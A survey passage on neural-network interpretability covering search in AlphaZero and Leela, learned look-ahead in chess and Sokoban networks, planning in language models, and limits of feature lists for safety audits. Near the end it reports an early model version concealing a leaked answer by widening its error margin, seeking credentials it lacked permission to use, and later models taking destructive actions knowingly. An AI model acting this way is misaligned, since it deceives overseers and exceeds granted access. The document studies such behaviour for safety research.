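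*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for a newer Leela network of 2,374 with its policy alone and 2,466 with its value alone, on a scale tied to one of the programs in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. With only one move of look-ahead, a network is now about as strong as AlphaZero was with 400 simulations, but still almost 400 points weaker than the older Leela was with 400. Better networks also make the search stronger. With the new network, the full engine gained more than 100 points over a version with an older one.

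### Does training move the reasons into the network?

AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches, so a defender of feature lists could argue that the network might eventually learn whatever the search discovers. The reasons for AlphaZero's moves would then be inside the network.

After each search, the program turns the visit counts into proportions and adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to them. In the example above, the target would be 60% for A and 40% for B, where the policy had given them 30% and 70%. The network also learns to predict who won the game. But the policy target contains only the result of the search, not the evaluations of +0.6 and −0.3 or the positions they belonged to. The network has to find some feature of the current position that goes with such results, and that feature may have little to do with why the search preferred A.

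There is also a limit to how much a network can work out in one run. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested the policy of the newer Leela network on puzzles with a forced checkmate. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the policy chose a winning move at every step. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two and 92.6% of mates in three, but only 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five.

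Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play itself without search. They reasoned that visit counts are an imperfect target for a player that cannot search. After 2,000 training steps, the network solved about 81% of mates in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength rose by at most about 17 points, and they warn that even this may be inflated because they picked the best of many versions. Another version, trained only to solve puzzles, improved much more at puzzles but lost about 258 points of playing strength. A network can evidently learn more of what a search would find, but a few thousand steps of extra training are far from enough to replace the search.

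Sandmann and colleagues measured what the search adds in positions where the network goes wrong. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the final output of an older Leela network favours the wrong move, although an earlier layer had favoured the right one. They then ran the full engine on these puzzles with different limits on how many positions it could search. (With a limit of one, it just plays the policy's favourite move.)

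| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with the right first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

The team also ran the kind of search that Leela uses to produce training targets. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. These positions most likely never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have been trained towards the right move. Instead, it had learned patterns that work in most games and applied them in positions where they fail. The search corrected almost all of these mistakes. For those moves, an account of the network's policy would explain why the program nearly played a different move.

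Each of these puzzles has one clearly winning move, and the team selected them because the network fails on them. Since they aren't typical positions, they show that the search can be decisive but not how often it is.

### Cutting the tree down to a reason

A tree with thousands of entries is too large for a person to use as an explanation, but much of it may be irrelevant. Researchers can find out which parts matter the same way they test features, by changing something and observing the result.

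In the ten-simulation example, A received five evaluations of +0.6. If we change the first of them, in simulation 6, to −0.3 and rerun the rest of the search, B wins by six visits to four. If we instead change any one of the other four, A still wins by six to four. The evaluation in simulation 10 can't affect the result, because the program adds the visit whatever the value is. The decision therefore depended far more on the first evaluation than on any of the others, though changing the other four together produces a tie.

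How far we can prune depends on the position. If A forces checkmate in two, the whole reason is the first move and a mating answer to each possible reply, even if the search looked at a thousand other positions. But A might instead be slightly better than B in hundreds of continuations, none of which the opponent is forced to play. Then we can cut any one branch with almost no effect, but if we cut most of them we lose the reason. Smith's argument is strongest for moves like this.

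The case for locating the reason in a deep search tree is weak for many of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move its policy preferred. The program still needed search, because the policy never compares these two values, but the comparison looks only one move ahead, so we wouldn't need a deep tree to explain why the program switched moves.

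### Features averaged over the tree

Features can also explain the evaluations. The network computes each value from an activation, and researchers can look for features in that activation. McGrath and colleagues' probes for king safety and material would work as well on a position deep in the tree as on the current one.

In a simple case this could explain the whole choice. Suppose the network's value were 0.9*k* − 0.3, where *k* is a feature that measures how exposed the opponent's king is, from 0 to 1. The evaluations of +0.6 after A then come from positions where *k* is 1, and those of −0.3 after B from positions where *k* is 0. Because *Q* is the average of the evaluations, it equals 0.9 times the average *k*, minus 0.3. The average *k* is 0.87 after A and 0.14 after B. The difference of 0.73, multiplied by 0.9, accounts for the entire gap of 0.66 between the two moves' *Q* values. "A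 exposes the king" would be a good explanation of why the search preferred A.

So the claim that no single feature holds the reason needs qualifying. In this case one *kind* of feature explains the whole choice, but only through its values in ten different activations, which only the search combines. Looking at *k* in the current position would tell us nothing about the difference between A and B. A list of the network's features would include *k* without showing that it determined this move.

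A real value output depends on many features and is not just their weighted sum, so the averages would account for only part of the gap. They would also explain only the *Q* values, not the visit counts, which also depend on the policy and the order of events. Schut and colleagues' concept vectors, fitted to lines from the search, are a step towards this kind of explanation.

### Programs that explain a search

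Some researchers have tried to generate explanations from the search tree, without looking inside a network. Much of this work is at an early stage.

Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built an explainer for a system that can play more than 1,400 board games. The explainer uses extra statistics that some versions of tree search already collect, such as how well a move has done on average regardless of the position, or whether the search has proved a win. It uses no knowledge of any particular game. Rules select the most informative statistics and insert them into ready-made sentences.

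This works best when the search has proved something. In one example from the game Breakthrough, the program gives a short, real reason for its move, which is that it leads to a proven win in two turns, and shows the most likely continuation. An example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, is much less convincing. The program rates its position as balanced, at about 55%, but describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. A reader who took this literally would wonder why it hadn't played one of the 89. The search had probably tried most of those moves only a few times and happened to get good results. It had used 1,111 of its 4,671 simulations on the move it chose.

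Kowalski and colleagues present such examples as a proof of concept and did not measure whether the explanations help anyone.

Other explainers let the user ask questions. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes one called LogiEx, which sorts each question into a type, translates it into a logical formula, checks the formula against the tree and has a language model put the answer into words. This ties the answer closely to the search, but experts have to write new formulas and variables for each new problem. Lu and colleagues tried to do without them by giving a language model, Llama 3.3, the recorded tree and a detailed prompt. If someone asks about a move that the search barely considered, their system is meant to search further from that point before answering. This is sensible, because often all the tree can show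 in answer to "why not B?" is that B's early results were poor.

They tested it on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid on which a character slides on ice and has to avoid holes. The language model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases and the action it concerned in 15. A hand-written procedure decided correctly every time whether the tree contained enough evidence. The final explanations passed all the checks in 15 cases.

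Those checks tested only whether an explanation mentioned the relevant evidence, not whether it was correct. The language model was given all the numbers, but the one explanation that Lu and colleagues print in full includes a reason that its own figures contradict. It correctly states that the agent went left because that action had the highest average value. It adds that the agent rejected going down because of its high risk, 34.1%, but it gives the risk of going left as 58.4%, which would make down the safer choice. A few lines later it gives the risk of going down as 78.4%. Lu and colleagues criticise the same answer for being long-winded and for leaving out an available action, and they call their results preliminary.

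Neither study tested a search guided by a network like AlphaZero's. An explainer for such a program would have to find the branches that decided the move and identify what in those positions led to the network's evaluations. The explainers in these studies attempt the first task, while interpretability research has mostly addressed the second.

### Where outside search is in use today

The strongest chess programs still use tree search around a network. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela won three online computer tournaments with the new network, beating Stockfish in the final of one. Stockfish also combines a network with an outside search, but it uses a much smaller network and relies more on the search.

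Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses an AlphaZero-style search to look for mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A successful search produces an explicit reason why the theorem is true, in the form of a proof whose steps anyone can check. But the proof doesn't explain why the program tried those steps and not others. To explain that, we would again need to examine the search.

Smith used AlphaZero only as a clear case of a system whose choices might have no explicit reasons behind them, and said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. The nearest comparison may be with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Sandmann and colleagues point out that during training, such a model produces several chains for each problem, and the training makes the steps of the successful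 ones more likely. As in AlphaZero, the network is trained on the results of exploration. But each chain is a single path, and nothing averages values back through a tree. When the trained model answers a question with one chain of thought, the computation that leads to the answer takes place in the network's activations and the text it writes, with no outside table of visits.

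## Look-ahead learned inside a network, 2024 to 2026

AlphaZero's search runs outside its network and keeps its results in a table, so a probe of a single activation cannot reach them. A network that learned to look ahead within its own layers would have to pass results from layer to layer as activations, where researchers could look for them. Since 2024, several teams have found such results in networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

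### The third move in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without the outside search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a separate activation for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target. The team guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

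They needed positions that the network was unlikely to solve by rule of thumb. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the main network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the best line in those. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn, and the knight move makes sense only because White's rook can then give checkmate on h4.

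The team used patching to find which squares mattered. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the main network on the original position, replaced the activation for one square at one layer with the corresponding activation from the altered position, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move.

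At layer 10, replacing the activation for the third move's target lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The 61 squares exclude the first move's target and the square the team had altered, because both were bound to matter. In the example, the network's decision to put a knight on g6 depends on what it has stored about h4.

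Attention heads seem to carry this information between squares. Each head computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which control how much information passes from one square to the other. In one head in layer 12, the weight for passing information from the third move's target to the first move's target was the largest of all in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

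Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. For the heads matching the piece that makes the third move, the team blocked the information carried away from that move's target square. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from its future square.

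### A probe that relates two squares

Jenner's team also trained a probe to read off the best move two turns ahead. Given the first move's target, *t*, the probe gives every square *y* a score. Leaving out a constant, the score is

score(*y*) = (*U h*_y)·(*V h*_t),

where *h*_y and *h*_t are the activations for the two squares, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the team fitted. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move, and a second probe of the same form finds the square that the piece comes from. The first probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe fitted to a network with random weights.

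This probe is *bilinear*, unlike the linear probes in earlier sections. A linear probe reads every activation along one fixed direction, whereas this probe's direction depends on *h*_t, the activation for the first move's target. For example, suppose *U* and *V* leave the activations unchanged. If *h*_t is (1, 0), the probe reads the first unit of each of the other squares, and if *h*_t is (0, 1), it reads the second. A square with the activation (3, 1) scores 3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

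The result therefore shows that the third move can be recovered from a relation between two squares, but not that the network has a direction for "rook to h4". It also isn't a counterexample to linear features, because the team did not test whether a linear probe would fail, and because attention heads, which inspired the probe, compute their weights from pairs of activations in much the same way.

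### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell for more distant moves and was low for the seventh, though still higher than for a random network. Patching showed that the target square of the fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head was most important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as on g6. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. This qualifies the earlier result, because the opponent's reply lands on the first move's target in 83% of the 22,500 filtered puzzles but only 47% of the original ones. But the head also responded to the same pattern of captures later in a line,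 which Cruz takes as a sign that the network has learned something general about move sequences rather than a separate rule for each turn.

Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line per puzzle. Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is weak evidence that the network compares the two lines, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one of the two leading moves will raise the other. The experiment does show that future moves from both lines can affect the choice.

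### Patterns or calculation?

Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The forum post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues for pattern matching. It suggests that the network may have learned many arrangements of pieces in which a certain sequence of moves works, including which squares the pieces must be able to reach later. A general procedure for calculating moves should also work in unfamiliar positions, but a network that relies on patterns would need to see many versions of each pattern.

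The post tests this on 1,895 composed chess problems, which are unlike normal games. The network found the first move in slightly more than half. If it had calculated a forced mate, it should have been confident of winning, and longer mates should have been harder. But it estimated its chance of winning at only about 40% when it found the first move, regardless of the mate's length, and about 30% when it didn't. It also tended to find the first move more often in longer mates.

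Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that the network often finds the first move without calculating the moves that make it work. His team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a weaker network could solve. He accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The result for longer mates may also depend on scoring only the first move. Miłosz and colleagues, who required every move to be correct, found that a newer Leela network did worse as mates got longer.

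The two sides disagree less than it may seem. A pattern that includes "the rook can reach h4 after the pawn captures" uses information about a future move, which is all Jenner's team meant by look-ahead. The composed problems are evidence against a general, reliable calculating procedure, which his team had not claimed to find.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

The last section used Sandmann and colleagues' 8,648 puzzles to measure the value of outside search. The same puzzles also test what look-ahead does inside the network. An earlier layer solves each one, but the final output gets it wrong. The team found them by applying the network's output stage to the activations after each layer, with the contributions of all later layers set to zero.

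An earlier layer might have chosen the right move by luck, so the team repeated Jenner's tests. Patching the third move's target again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single weight in the layer-12 head again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The bilinear probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solves. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the weight reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead still raised the right move's probability, but something else outweighed it.

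Sandmann's team suspected that the network preferred safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. They measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish's scores for threats and king safety, and found that the last layers put more weight on safety.

They then steered the network against this preference. Using ordinary positions, they worked out which change to the activations would most increase the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. This change at layer 13, just before the final layer, recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

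This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer without steering. Some of the improvement must therefore come from generally bolder play, which puzzles tend to reward, rather than from uncovering solutions the network had already found.

Finding an algorithm in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Suppose only two moves are possible, a quiet move with a score of 0 and a sacrifice. Look-ahead adds 3 to the sacrifice's score, and a bias against losing material subtracts 4. The total is −1, which gives the sacrifice a probability of 27%, so the network plays the quiet move. Removing the look-ahead lowers the score to −4 and the probability to 2%. This intervention would correctly show that the look-ahead works and affects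 the output, but a researcher who relied on it alone would wrongly predict the sacrifice.

### One missed mate, feature by feature

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind such a mistake in a newer Leela network. They trained sparse dictionaries to replace both its MLP and attention layers. In the position they studied most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture.

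Some of the features corresponded to recognisable chess concepts. One marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and it was inactive on h7. When the team copied the feature's activation from a neighbouring square to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated h7 as defended.

The cause of the mistake was less obvious. Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%, although the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues traced its influence through later features concerned with protecting the queen and with threats from enemy rooks and queens, and concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence. A catalogue would correctly label the feature "own pawn", but explaining why it lowers the probability of the mate also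 requires tracing how it affects later features.

The team also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-rated moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features across both. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, using separate features. The architecture encourages this by scoring each move from its start and end squares, and the overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Some features had no clear meaning, and many were easier to interpret as part of a chain than in isolation.

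### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no outside search and no built-in model of what its moves would do. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the grid.

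The team trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next enter it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes on the raw picture of the level. A probe that used only the 32 numbers for the square itself did almost as well as one that also used the eight surrounding squares, so the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

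The probes' predictions, when drawn on the grid, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route. When the team made the network wait five turns before acting, the predictions became more accurate as it kept computing.

To test whether the network follows these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, a vector pointing towards it. The table shows how often the network then took the long route to solve the level, compared with when they added random vectors of a similar length.

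| Layer changed | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels made for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on hard levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Using it to change a box's direction worked in 49.3% of attempts, or 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three other directions. The probe for the player's movements was also reasonably accurate, but using it to change the activations worked only 7.1% of the time. The planned paths of the boxes therefore seem to matter more than the planned path of the player.

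### Channels that carry the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) were able to read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as "path channels", which show where a box or the player will go. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Some of the other 37 mark objects or the next action, and they found no clear meaning for 21.

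The team then erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting the channels respond to the current picture. Erasing the path channels caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

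Changing the channels directly also controlled the network better than using probes. It succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for player movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probe. The team attributes the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

This is one of the best cases for localisation. Single channels carry much of the plan, and a channel's value at a given square is a single unit. The argument about axes in the section on neurons helps explain why, because this type of network applies its non-linear operations to each unit separately. The network also applies the same weights at every square, which makes it natural to store information about a square in that square's own units, whereas a language model has no such grid.

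The network builds a plan using *kernels*, small grids of weights that connect the channels and update each square from its neighbours. Some kernels extend a path forwards from a box, for example by copying activity in a "right" channel one square to the right. Others extend paths backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity to a channel for another direction, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along a path, erasing a route that leads nowhere.

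If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. When the team removed the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active. The team also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. After they multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

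Even this network has a preference for short routes that no channel seems to represent, which makes the preference tacit in Dennett's terms. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because it received a small penalty for every step during training, but the team found that the path channels don't record a route's length. Paths grow by only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one generally connects first and suppresses the other.

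### How close this comes to search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates their likely outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. They found strong evidence of a plan in the network but could not find values attached to the alternatives, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense.

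The path channels bring the Sokoban network closer to meeting the definition. Rival routes can exist at the same time, obstacles weaken them, and the strongest wins. The 2025 team likens a route's strength to an estimate of its value, though the strength doesn't track the reward the network would receive. It seems fair to call this a search, but it works by spreading activity across a grid instead of trying one sequence of moves after another.

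The case for search is weaker in Leela's network. The network uses information about future moves, sometimes from more than one line, but nobody has shown how it evaluates the positions at the end of those lines or compares them. It also has only 15 layers, far too few for the hundreds of successive evaluations that a search run outside the network can make.

Nobody has found a copy of AlphaZero's tree search in these networks, but probes, patching and dictionaries can detect traces of look-ahead. This partly answers the worry about tacit reasons in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. When a network itself looks ahead, later layers need the intermediate results, so it has to store them. But the rules for producing and comparing those results are still in the weights, not in the features.

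### Planning in language models

Smith doubted that anyone would find a literal tree search in a language model, and the evidence so far is consistent with that. Researchers have found that some models choose a word in advance and prepare for it, which is a much simpler kind of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it.

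Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. They were ordinary features for the word, not specific to planning, so no one could have told from their labels that the model was using them to plan.

The models planned less over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models completed the rhyme more than half the time but seldom shaped the rest of the second line to suit the rhyming word. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does shape the line this way. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme and influenced the words leading up to it.

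Other studies find similar limits. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that several models contained information about a coming rhyme, but that patching at the line break revealed a plan in use there only in Google's Gemma-3-27B. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that two models' activations predicted nearby future tokens much better than more distant ones.

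None of these studies found a model generating several plans and comparing their values. But they mostly looked for information about one future word, and their tests might not detect such a comparison. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models, so larger models may look further ahead. The Sokoban network shows that a learned search need not resemble a tree, so researchers who look only for branching lines of moves or words could miss other kinds of search.

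## What a list of features can show about a system's safety

A complete list of a network's features might support claims about how the network behaves on any input, whereas behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Elhage and colleagues suggested this use of features in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Olah (2023) described it in *Interpretability Dreams* as a long-term aim that guided his team's research.

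### From a list to a guarantee

Olah wanted to be able to claim, for example, that a model will never lie to people or manipulate them. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a set of inputs, but this claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any they have tried. There are far too many possible activations to check each one, but a list of features would be much shorter. If every activation is a combination of listed features, a statement about the whole list covers, in some sense, everything the model can do.

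A model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. It needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel, for example. Elhage and colleagues therefore saw that checking the list for dangerous entries, though simplest, would not be quite the right test. They suggested a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. To check this, an auditor would have to trace connections as well as read labels. Olah called the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

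An auditor who finds nothing dangerous in a list of a model's features needs four premises to conclude that the model is safe. Earlier sections give a counterexample to each one.

| Premise | Counterexample | How the audit could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some inner state stands for every relevant fact | The Sokoban network prefers short routes, but its path channels don't record a route's length | Parts that each look harmless produce a harmful tendency together |
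| Each such state has a direction | Small recurrent networks store a token's position as the size of a vector | The dangerous variable is not something the list can contain |
| The list includes every direction | The entry for "starts with S" is inactive on the word "short" | The entry is missing, or fails in the case that matters |
| A person can understand each entry alone | The feature for White's own pawn on g2 leads Leela's network to miss a checkmate | The auditor reads the entry and passes it as harmless |

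The circles that represent days of the week are a less serious problem for an auditor. They show that a list of single directions is not enough, but the auditor could list planes and curves as well.

The premise that the list is complete may be the furthest from the truth today. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Sparse autoencoders trained on real models may do better or worse, but a good reconstruction does not prove that they have found the right features.

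### Finding one danger and ruling out all of them

Smith argued in his 2024 essay that the importance of such gaps depends on whether researchers want to show that a model represents something worrying or to guarantee that it doesn't. Finding one worrying feature is enough to show that it does, but a guarantee requires auditors to be sure they have missed nothing.

A list that omits most of a model's features can be quite good at exposing a problem but almost worthless as evidence that there isn't one. Suppose that a dictionary has a 9% chance of containing any given feature, independently of the others. If 20 different features would each reveal that the model is deceiving its users, an auditor who reads the whole dictionary has an 85% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one feature would reveal the deception, the auditor has a 91% chance of missing it.

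A longer list would not help if no feature represents the danger. Smith pointed out that many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They have many separate habits that together serve this end, and nothing inside them has to represent it. A bacterium pursues the goal effectively, even if we might say it doesn't "really" represent it.

A language model could have a tacit goal of this kind. For example, 50 small rules of thumb might each add 0.1 to the log odds of an answer that keeps the user talking. Each rule would raise the odds by about 11%, which an auditor might well ignore. Together they would multiply the odds by about 150, and the model would behave as if it wanted to prolong the conversation.

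### Features active during a cover-up

The most dangerous behaviour may still be explicitly represented. Olah suggested that researchers might need to rule out only "deliberate" failures, though he thought it was very unclear how to define them. A model that hides something throughout a long task has to keep track of what it is hiding, so that information must be available to later steps, much as the results of look-ahead must be to later layers. Barez and colleagues cite one encouraging case in which researchers trained models to misbehave in ways that standard behavioural tests missed, and a later study detected the misbehaviour from the models' activations.

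Anthropic has found similar signs in models that nobody had deliberately trained to deceive. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports Anthropic's safety tests, describes a task where an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records because they held the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so the figure would not look suspiciously precise.

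No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active as the model chose the margin of error. The features helped to separate the accident from the concealment, but they did not uncover the plan by themselves, because the model had also written out its reasoning about the margin. Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

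These are good existence proofs, but Anthropic's experiments with the Preview model also show that a feature's label may reveal little about its effects. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the same feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad.

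Anthropic also tried to find out where the misbehaviour came from. The team cut transcripts off just before the misbehaviour and had two versions of the model continue them, one from after its initial training on text and one from after all further training. Further training had increased cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour the most, and had made deception and destructive actions slightly less common.

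The team could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because the features' effects had also changed during training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better and found examples that rewarded very similar behaviour. Anthropic concluded that these examples may explain some of the changes better than any general mechanism inside the model. We would expect this from a tacit tendency, although better tools might still find an explicit one.

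### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If a model represents something dangerous, a dictionary of features is only one way to detect it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders with linear probes. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious safety problems, they should already make some practical task easier.

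The task was to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The team used activations from layer 20 of a conversation-trained version of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kinds. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Some of these contained unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, which are additions meant to stop a model from refusing. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

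The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected dictionaries to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful entries has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. They found the opposite:

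- The best single entry could not even fit the training prompts properly.
- Probes that used about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation. With the original dictionary, this probe scored about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had therefore discarded some useful information.

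One possible explanation is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. Olah had similarly warned that a probe can detect dogs from a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, even if the network has not yet formed a feature for "dog". If the best direction for harmful intent were an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular dictionary entries, a probe limited to 20 of them could reach a cosine similarity of at most 0.45 with it. Alternatively, the model may have simple features for harm that the dictionary learned badly. The DeepMind team thought several such causes probably contributed.

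The dictionary did help in one way. An entry for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from the same year by Subhash Kantamneni and others, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws in a dataset.

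That study looked for situations where a concept is hard to detect and a dictionary ought to help. Dictionaries sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative. Smith and colleagues mention a study of biology-related misuse in which dictionaries did slightly better, but also one of deceptive behaviour in which linear probes won.

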